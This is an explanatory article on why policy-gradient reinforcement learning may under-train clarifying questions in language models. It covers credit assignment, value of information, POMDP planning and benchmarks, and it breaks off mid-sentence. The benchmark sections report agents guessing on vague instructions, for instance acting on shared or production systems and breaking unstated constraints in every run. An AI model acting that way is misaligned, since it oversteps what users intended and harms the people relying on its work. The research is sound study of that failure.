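# Why policy-gradient training under-learns information-seeking behaviour such as clarifying questions

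## Information-seeking actions and how policy gradients train a model

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks about what the user wants or knows before answering or acting. Suppose someone at a firm with offices in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, asks a language model for a report on "the Cambridge office". The model can guess and deliver a complete report immediately, perhaps about the wrong office, or it can ask which office the user means, which takes the user a few seconds to answer and delays the report.

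Most leading language models have gone through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This is usually done with policy-gradient algorithms. A question earns no score when the model asks it, so we might expect this training to produce models that ask too few questions. Determining whether it does, and whether the algorithm is the cause, requires some technical background.

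### Actions that pay later, if at all

Asking is only one way to find out. The model could also search the user's calendar for a trip to Boston, open the last report the user commissioned, or send a one-paragraph outline about the Massachusetts office and see whether the user objects. These are all information-seeking actions, meaning actions that an agent takes for what they reveal. The outline is a mixed case, because it does a little of the work while testing an assumption. Information-seeking actions can also be physical. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the pots may be in a cabinet and the utensils in a drawer. Opening the drawer doesn't cook anything, but the robot may need to find the utensils before it can make dinner.

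Asking "Which Cambridge?" earns a reward only at the end, when the report covers the right office. For the question to help, the user has to reply, the reply has to affect what the report should say, and the model has to use it. The reply would make no difference if the user wanted only a figure that is the same for both offices. Asking would also gain nothing if the user replied "Massachusetts" and the model still wrote about England.

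Decision theory usually values a question by what an ideal decision maker would do with the answer, which makes it easy to overlook whether the model itself can use it. *CLEAT* (2026), a training method for interactive agents, instead compares two continuations from the same point in a conversation under the same policy, one with a clarification and one in which the agent carries on as it normally would. By that measure, an excellent question can be worth nothing to a model that cannot yet act on the answer. A question can also be valuable because its answer makes further useful questions possible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes this benefit in a question's value, as when the answer "Massachusetts" lets the model ask which of that office's two departments the user has in mind.

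### The policy gradient

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the rule is the network itself, the situation is all the text so far, and the smallest action is producing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The question "Which Cambridge?" is a short sequence of such actions. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, including the request, any clarifying question and the user's reply to it, and the finished report. The return is the total reward from a given point in the rollout to its end. The baseline is the expected return from that point, and the advantage is the return minus the baseline. If such requests end with a score of 0.6 on average and this one ends with 1, the advantage is 0.4.

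The basic formula, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take as their starting point, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $J$ for the average return of its policy. $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts from the current policy. For every action in every sampled rollout, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make that action more likely, multiplies it by the advantage, and adds up the results. Actions become more likely if their rollout went better than expected and less likely if it went worse.

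Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the policy gradient from the average return, written as a sum of the returns of all possible rollouts, each weighted by the rollout's probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is also an average, which one can estimate by sampling rollouts. The logarithm of a rollout's probability is the sum of the log probabilities of the model's actions and of the environment's responses. The environment's terms do not depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero.

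In the Cambridge case, the user is the environment. The formula doesn't describe how users answer questions, so the effect of asking enters it only through the replies in sampled rollouts. An action that is never sampled adds nothing to the sum.

Subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of the average update. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

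and any number that does not depend on the chosen action cancels out. What a baseline does change is the noise. A single rollout is a poor guide to how good its actions were, and Lambert notes that the problem is worse when rewards are sparse, since many scores are then flat zeros or ones.

### PPO and GRPO

Two policy-gradient algorithms recur in work on language models, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

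Schulman and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates. This reuse is risky because the policy can drift far from the one that produced the data. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio beyond a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this limit averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the same method without it.

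For the baseline, PPO usually trains a second network, the value function, to predict the return from each point in the rollout. In a language model, it makes a separate prediction at every token, so different tokens in one rollout can have different advantages. In principle this suits clarifying questions well. If the value function has learned that reports go better once the office is known, its prediction rises when the user's reply arrives, and the question gets credit for that rise before the model has written any of the report. In practice, it is hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token because, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, points out, usually only the last token of an output gets a score. The value function is also typically about as large as the model itself.

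GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without it. For each task the model produces a group of rollouts, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and the group's average score is the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $G$ the size of the group. Take eight rollouts of which six succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before division by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure −0.75. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches nothing in that round.

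When only the outcome is scored, GRPO in its usual form gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, though it follows almost immediately from the definition, because neither the final score nor the group average depends on a token's position. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step and gives each token credit for the steps that follow, but that requires a model that can judge steps.

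The same rule also applies to multi-turn conversations. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies rollouts in which a turn may be reasoning, a tool call or an answer, and every token the model wrote shares one advantage. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice of masking text the model did not write, which excludes it from the update. The user's "Massachusetts" is therefore neither reinforced nor discouraged, and serves only as context for later tokens.

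If the model asks "Which Cambridge?", learns the answer and writes a good report, the same advantage makes both the question and the report's stock phrases more likely. If it botches a table after learning the answer, the question becomes less likely along with the table. *PBSD* (2026), which deals with agents that search over many steps, calls the final score a weak and noisy signal about any one turn. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that uniform credit dilutes the signal at the decisive tokens.

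GRPO can still reward a question. Over enough rollouts, botched tables occur both with and without a question, so their effect averages out and leaves whatever asking adds to the score. Mishra and colleagues describe a bias that grows with the number of turns, because GRPO measures every turn against the value of the opening situation instead of the situation at that turn. But this bias is in the estimate of each turn's advantage. By the identity above, an error that does not depend on the action at that turn cancels from the average gradient, leaving aside GRPO's adjustments for spread and length. Uniform credit does make the training signal noisier and learning slower, which can matter a great deal when questions are rare to begin with.

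### What the score measures

The formula does not specify where the reward comes from. Language models have two common sources of reward, which score a question very differently.

In preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually train a reward model to predict these choices and then use its output as the score. In the standard version, as Lambert explains, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the model's reply does not lead to another prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes this as a single-step decision problem. So if the reply is "Which Cambridge?", the user never answers and the model never writes the report. A judge may still prefer the question to a confident guess, but has to imagine the benefit of asking it.

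Outcome rewards come from tasks that a program can check. If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it gets 1 for answering 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the check is often a set of tests that the model's code must pass. Because the score reflects the final result, a useful question could in principle be rewarded. But the primes problem gives the model nothing to clarify, and in many such tasks nobody is there to answer.

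Newer training methods for agents, which act over many steps with tools, relax some of these restrictions. Zhang and colleagues separate ordinary text from structured actions, which either acquire information or change something in the environment. A clarifying question fits this division awkwardly because it is ordinary text meant to acquire information. It can earn reward during training only if the environment includes a real or simulated user who replies.

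Most developers combine these signals. Training for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025, included a large run of outcome-based training and ended with a mixture of outcome rewards and preference models. By 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were training separate specialists with heavy reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one model. If a finished model rarely asks clarifying questions, the cause may lie in any of these stages or in the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning began.

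### Hidden facts, beliefs and planning

The standard model for decisions of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts in steps and part of the situation is hidden from it. In the Cambridge case, the hidden part is the office the user has in mind, and the observations are the words the user types. A belief is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the things it cannot see, for example, perhaps even odds on the two offices before the question and near certainty after the reply. Beck and colleagues recall a result from POMDP theory that an optimal policy can depend either on the whole history of observations or on a summary such as the belief. A language model works from the history, which is the conversation itself, and this does not prevent it from asking at the right moments, even if it never writes down a probability.

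An agent can arrive at such a policy in two broad ways. One is to plan with a model of what its actions lead to. Before asking a question, the agent can predict the likely replies, estimate how good a report it could write after each, and compare the result with guessing now. The other is to train with policy gradients, which are model-free, meaning they learn from the results of sampled actions and use no such predictions. Textbooks usually treat the two separately. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), for example, covers policy gradients in one part and planning with learned models in the next. The distinction is less clear for language models, which can reason in their own text about what a user might say, whatever method trained them. Model-free training credits that reasoning only through its effect on the score.

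### Three explanations for a model that seldom asks

Suppose a trained model writes about the wrong Cambridge without asking which one the user meant. One explanation is an objective failure, meaning the training reward never made asking worthwhile. If judges consistently prefer a finished report to a question, or if every training task is complete as written, even a perfect learner would not ask, so a better training algorithm would not fix the problem.

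In a learning failure, asking would have raised the training reward, but the model either did not learn to ask or stopped asking as training continued. It may have asked so rarely that no questions appeared in the rollouts, or the benefit of asking may have been too small to detect amid the variation in reward caused by everything that happened afterwards. Asking also raises the reward only once the model can use the answers, which it can practise only by asking.

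Asking few questions may also be the right or intended behaviour. A wrong guess may do less harm than an interruption, or a developer may have decided that users dislike questions and trained the model to ask fewer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* treats the effort that users choose to spend as a limit the assistant should learn to work within. Training may well teach a model to ask whenever the task requires it, in which case the premise that it under-learns this behaviour is false. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model, with a faulty objective at one stage of training and poor learning at another.

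The remedies differ, so it matters which explanations a piece of evidence can tell apart. A benchmark of finished models can show that they ask too little for the task, but it can seldom show why, because the developers of the most complex models do not publish their full training recipes. Records of real use and developers' written instructions can help show whether somebody chose the low rate. In mathematical analysis and experiments with small artificial agents, the reward is known, so a researcher can work out the best policy and check whether training reaches it, though the size of any shortfall may not carry over to a large pretrained network. Training runs with language models can separate a faulty objective from a failure of learning if they change one thing at a time. If a model trained with the same algorithm begins to ask once the reward covers the whole conversation, the objective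 was at fault. The learning is at fault if, under a fixed reward, training settles on a policy that does not ask even though one that asks would score higher.

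## What a question is worth to an ideal decision maker

To judge whether a model asks too few questions, we need to know how many it should ask. We can use decision theory to work this out for an ideal decision maker, who starts with sensible probabilities, makes full use of every answer and always chooses the act with the best expected result. No language model is like this, but the ideal gives us a standard to measure models against, which we can calculate exactly for small problems.

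### The value of information

The calculation goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is the expected result of deciding after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of deciding now. In roughly the notation of *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the value of a question $q$ is

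$$V(q)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid o]\Big]-\max_y\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)],$$

where $o$ is the answer, $y$ is what the assistant then does, and $U(y)$ is how good that is for the user. In the first term, the assistant can choose a different act for each answer. In the second, it has to choose one act and hope.

Suppose a user asks for a report on "the Cambridge office" and is equally likely to mean either of two offices. A report on the right office is worth 1, a report on the wrong one is worth 0, and asking which one they mean subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience. Guessing yields 0.5 on average. Asking guarantees the right report and yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The answer is therefore worth 0.5, or 0.4 after the deduction for asking.

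Usually the assistant has some hint. If the more likely office has probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and asking still earns 0.9, so asking is better only when $p$ is below 0.9. The threshold is higher when mistakes do more harm. If a wrong report scores −1 because somebody acts on it, guessing earns $2p-1$ on average, and the assistant should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.95.

The value of asking also depends on how accurate the answers are. Suppose the user reads questions carelessly and names the wrong office 15% of the time. At even odds, asking is still better than guessing, since it earns 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. But if the assistant is already 80% sure, guessing is better. If it is more than 85% sure, the answer is worth nothing even if asking carries no penalty, because the assistant should choose the likelier office whatever the user says.

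### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

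The proof rests on one inequality. Let $f(j,k)$ be the probability of getting answer $k$ multiplied by the expected utility of act $j$ given that answer. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each answer, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. The agent on the left cannot do worse, because it could still choose the same act every time. It does strictly better unless a single act is best for every answer. In the Cambridge case at even odds, the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the right side is 0.5.

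Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists the theorem's assumptions. The agent must give up nothing to get the evidence, not even time or other opportunities. Looking must not affect the facts that decide which act succeeds. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that after learning something it adopts the probabilities it previously had conditional on that thing. It must also know in advance that it will do so.

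One counterexample is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. You can learn its position from a glance only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. So if the position is odd, looking makes you think it is probably even, and if it is even, looking makes you think it is probably odd. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, or 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is odd. Before looking, you would rightly buy neither. After looking, you always buy the losing one, and you know before you look that you will.

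Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this, but more ordinary failures matter more for language models. Ahmed and Salow mention earlier work by John Geanakoplos that attributed exceptions to agents forgetting things, taking signals at face value or believing what they would like to be true. So the theorem does not guarantee that asking helps a model that loses track of the reply. It also does not apply directly to questions that take up a user's time, because the assistant then has to weigh the value of the answer against that time.

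### Information gain

A popular alternative is to measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not this improves the decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta),$$

where $b(\theta)$ is the probability the agent gives to each possibility $\theta$. It is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 3 bits for eight. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it.

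Suppose the assistant knows neither which Cambridge the user means nor which of eight equally likely departments the user works in. Asking about the department gains 3 bits of information but is worth nothing, because the report would be the same for every department. Asking which Cambridge the user means gains only 1 bit but is worth 0.5. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the department first.

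A question can also be worth asking when little uncertainty remains. Suppose the English office has probability 0.95, and a wrong report is worth −10 because it sends confidential figures to the wrong people. The remaining uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, but guessing has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, while asking has a value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) objects on these grounds to the common practice of asking until uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives a more natural example. A user wants a picture of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask what they are eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably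 matters more. Information gain does not reflect this because it does not depend on what the picture is for.

Information gain has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how good each outcome would be, which is often the hardest part to get right. It can also identify useful questions that a short-sighted calculation of value would rule out.

### Questions that pay only together

Suppose the assistant has to lay out prices for a client. It should use one currency if the user and the client are in the same country and two if they are not. The user and the client are each equally likely to be in England or Massachusetts, independently of each other. The right layout is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and each question again subtracts 0.1.

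Guessing earns 0.5. If the assistant asks only where the user is and learns "England", the client is still equally likely to be in either country, so the chance of choosing the right layout is still 0.5. Asking only about the client doesn't improve that chance either. Each question reduces the reward by 0.1, so asking one earns 0.4, but asking both earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

An assistant that values each question as if it would have to act immediately afterwards will never ask the first one. The correct calculation works backwards from the last question. Once the assistant knows where the user is, asking about the client raises its expected result from 0.5 to 0.9. The first question makes that 0.9 possible for a penalty of 0.1, so it is worth asking.

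Information gain does better here, at least if the assistant measures its uncertainty about the two locations, because each answer then provides one bit. If it measures only its uncertainty about whether the locations match, the first answer provides no information and the problem returns. The assistant could also ask a better question, such as "Are you and the client in the same country?", which tells it what it needs to know and leaves a reward of 0.9 after the 0.1 penalty for asking. But an assistant can't always find one question that covers every fact it needs, particularly when it has to run a test or search a file for each one.

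### Planning over beliefs

To value sequences of questions properly, the agent has to plan several steps ahead, which it can do by treating the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains how to turn a problem with hidden facts into one without them by treating the agent's belief as its situation. The agent doesn't know which office the user means, but it knows that it gives each a probability of 0.5.

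After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule to a new belief $b_{a,o}$. The value of a belief under the best possible policy then satisfies

$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big].$$

The first part is the immediate reward $R$ of the action, averaged over the hidden situations $s$ that the agent considers possible. The second part is the value of the beliefs the agent may end up with. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a question, the first part is just the penalty for asking, and any benefit comes from the second.

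The equation has no special term for information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

The standard illustration is the tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

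With no information, opening a door earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure it is there, and opening the right-hand door earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still worse than the −1 for listening again. If the next sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to about 97% and opening the right-hand door earns about 6.7. If it comes from the right, the probability returns to 50%. Over a long game, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five.

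The agent doesn't have to calculate probabilities to follow this policy. It only has to keep count.

The tiger problem also shows the danger of looking only one step ahead. Suppose the agent plays once and can walk away with a reward of 0. Listening once before deciding just lowers its reward by 1, because a single sound never justifies opening a door. If it listens twice and opens a door only when the sounds agree, its expected reward is about 5, or 3 after subtracting 1 for each time it listens. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore walks away, when looking two steps ahead would have led it to stay.

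Looking further ahead quickly takes far more computation, because a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two possible sounds, a four-step plan contains 15 choices, so there are about 14 million possible plans. A five-step plan contains 31 choices, so there are more than 600 trillion. Good algorithms discard most plans without examining them, but Kaelbling and colleagues found that even theirs became impractical beyond about 15 hidden states and 15 observations. Approximate methods work on much larger problems, and the same researchers had already used them to find a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states.

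Researchers can use exact planning to find the right answer for a toy problem, then check a trained agent against it. A conversation has far too many possible replies to list, so they can only estimate how often a real assistant should ask questions.

### Assistance games

So far we have specified the reward ourselves. In practice, the assistant's most common uncertainty is about what the user wants, and so about what the reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

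Both players receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state of the world, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn the rest from what the human does. In the Cambridge case, $\theta$ is the office the user has in mind.

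In this game, the assistant doesn't need a separate reward for asking questions. It asks because a report on the right office is more useful to the user, and what is good for the user is by definition good for the assistant. Wasting the user's time is bad for both, so the assistant has no reason to ask about the department. If a designer instead added a reward for every question, the assistant could earn it by asking about things that make no difference.

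The human also has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the human should make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to act this way would conclude only that the human prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that the human values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

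A user who understands what the assistant doesn't know can make a question unnecessary by writing "the Cambridge office, the one in Massachusetts". The ideal number of questions therefore depends partly on how people write their requests. An assistant that rarely asks may ask enough questions for colleagues who explain themselves well, but too few for everyone else.

A game between two players with private information is usually much harder to solve than a one-player problem, but this one is easier because the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game can be reduced to an ordinary POMDP, and that the robot can act optimally based on the current state and its belief about $\theta$. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is also a POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025)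 use this result in *AssistanceZero* to train a building assistant in a version of Minecraft.

This gives us a precise standard, but only relative to a model of the user. The model must include how likely each wish is and how people with that wish tend to speak and answer. If the assistant's model gives no probability to the Massachusetts office, asking has no value under that model, and not asking counts as perfect behaviour. The same happens if the assistant wrongly expects users to name the office whenever they mean the less obvious one.

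### When not to ask

An ideal assistant often doesn't ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) says that a system unsure of the user's intentions should be able to talk to the user efficiently, while taking into account the burden of needless interruptions. Horvitz's Lookout system, built at Microsoft, tried to recognise when someone reading an email might want to schedule an appointment, and to decide whether to start a dialogue, when to step in and when to act.

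Such a system can make an appointment, ask first, or do nothing. Suppose a wanted appointment is worth 1, an unwanted one −1, and no appointment 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for interrupting the user with a question. If the probability that the user wants the appointment is $p$, the expected value is $2p-1$ for making it and $p-0.1$ for asking first. The system should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.1, ask when it is between 0.1 and 0.9, and make the appointment without asking when it is above 0.9. A larger penalty narrows the middle range from both ends, and at 0.5 the range disappears.

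The assistant may also be able to find out without asking. Suppose that searching the user's calendar lowers the payoff by 0.02 and half the time reveals which Cambridge they mean. Searching first, and asking only if the search fails, halves the number of questions and earns an average of 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93, compared with 0.9 for asking straight away. Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either, and would find it easier to react to a draft. And where users can easily correct a wrong guess, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note, it may be best to act first.

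All of these verdicts depend on the assumed penalty of 0.1 per question. The right penalty varies with the user, the moment and the number of questions the assistant has already asked. A test that omits the penalty cannot mark an assistant down for asking needlessly. By Good's theorem, an ideal agent could ask before every task in such a test without lowering its expected score.

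## Benchmarks of how finished models ask

A model can go wrong with questions in four ways. If a user asks for a report on the Cambridge office, meaning the one in Massachusetts, the model may write about England without asking which Cambridge they meant. It may ask even when the request already names the state, or it may ask something irrelevant, such as which department the user works in. It may also ask the right question, be told "Massachusetts" and write about England anyway. All four make the model less useful, but only the first is under-asking, so a benchmark has to distinguish them before its results can be evidence about whether training teaches models to ask too little.

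### Ask2Decide

The most careful attempt so far is Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks that Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) published in November in *From Questions to Decisions*. The tasks include routing vans, rostering nurses and blending sweets. The agent gets a short request and a set of records, while a simulated user, the "operator", has several facts about the day that are missing or wrong in the records. For example, the records may allow a vehicle to return at 11:40 when it has to be back by 10:00. The agent can question the operator and run a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a mathematically stated problem. The agent is told that its first plan will count, so it should ask before it plans.

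The researchers use the same kind of solver to work out how much each hidden fact matters. A plan's loss $\ell$ is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. The regret of a hidden fact $h$ is

$$\Delta_h=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta),\;\ell(x;\theta_h)\},$$

where $x$ is a plan, $\theta$ is the problem without the fact and $\theta_h$ the problem with it. This is the loss that the safest single plan can still suffer if the agent doesn't know which problem it faces. It resembles the value of information but looks at the worse case instead of the average, so it needs no probabilities.

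A hidden fact can lower the best achievable result and still have zero regret. In the sweet-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing the price. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe. A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In one shared-ride task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 by itself and 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts. Similarly, the two currency questions in the previous section were useful only together.

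Many of the decisive facts have "twins", which are facts that sound equally important but don't change the best plan. For example, the twin of the 10:00 deadline is a 10:40 deadline for the other vehicle. An agent that asks about everything will learn decisive facts and twins at the same rate, while one that thinks about its plan should learn more of the decisive facts than of the twins.

Tang and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. When the request contained every fact, the models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks. When the models had to find the facts out, the range rose to 58–98%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its average loss still rose from 0.03 to 0.60. Lack of information was therefore the main problem, although some models also struggled with the larger tasks even when given every fact.

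GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, so it failed mostly by not asking. The other three models asked between four and eight questions per task and learned 39–52% of the decisive facts, compared with 32–41% of the twins. This slight preference for decisive facts disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, which make up most of that group. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins. These percentages are rough because each model attempted each task only once.

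The test is harder than working in most offices in one respect, because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Any other constraints?" gets no information, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the 10:00 deadline. The comparison with twins also relies on hindsight. The second vehicle's new deadline turned out not to matter, but an earlier one might have, and the agent can't tell without asking. Even an ideal agent would therefore ask about some of the twins.

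If the operator rejects the first plan, the agent can revise it twice. With these revisions, GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it had asked almost nothing, because a rejection also provides information. Where a wrong first plan does no harm, submitting one and waiting for complaints can be a sensible way to find out what the user wants. Scoring only the final result does not separate this approach from asking good questions.

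### Failing to ask

Models can stop asking too early even when their instructions require them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 tasks adapted from Upwork freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. In each task, a coding agent questions a simulated client until it chooses to end the conversation, then builds the software without further help. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

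Agents can work out some of the remaining requirements from the project's files, but they clearly did worse without the full set. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test on 6% of tasks when it couldn't talk to the client, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. In an environment like this, rewarding agents for passing the tests would favour asking, and probably asking for longer than GPT-5.6 Luna did.

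Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, estimated how much of the drop in success under unclear instructions comes from runs in which the agent doesn't ask. They took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or left them out. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs, compared with an estimated 36.6% with answers and 76.5% with complete instructions. Most of the shortfall therefore came from runs without a question.

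Agents did even worse when constraints were missing, completing 77.5% of those tasks but breaking an unstated rule every time. It's hard to call all of this a failure to ask, since an agent that sees no sign of a rule has little reason to ask about it.

Decision theory more clearly favours asking when the instruction is visibly vague and a mistake would be serious. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within bounds when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

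The share of all runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents rightly asked more often when the target was vaguer, but higher stakes made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs when the operation was contained and 47.1% when it affected a shared or production system. By the calculation in the previous section, an assistant should need much more confidence before it acts in the second case.

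In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) examined whether models fail to ask because they don't notice their own uncertainty. They used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. They separately prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 for the probability that each piece was the right one. From the most detailed descriptions to the vaguest, the entropy of these probabilities rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits, not far from the 4.6 bits of a blind guess, and the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Yet the models asked for clarification on only 3.5–16.7% of turns.

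So the models could often report that they were unsure but seldom acted on it. Their reports also failed to reflect some errors, since adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the uncertainty they reported. When the models didn't mention their uncertainty, people often missed the errors too. In a separate study with 210 participants, those who saw only the model's ordinary messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices.

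### Asking needlessly

SWE-Clar doesn't limit the number of questions or penalize useless ones. Ask2Decide doesn't lower the plan's score for useless questions either, but the twins show how many questions are wasted, and the operator sends at most 15 messages.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, penalise useless questions directly. They took 300 software and database tasks and gave each several gaps, usually three to five, by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. The agent can question a simulated human, which supplies a missing fact if the question targets it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Precision is the share of questions that hit a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions fill. The score combines them:

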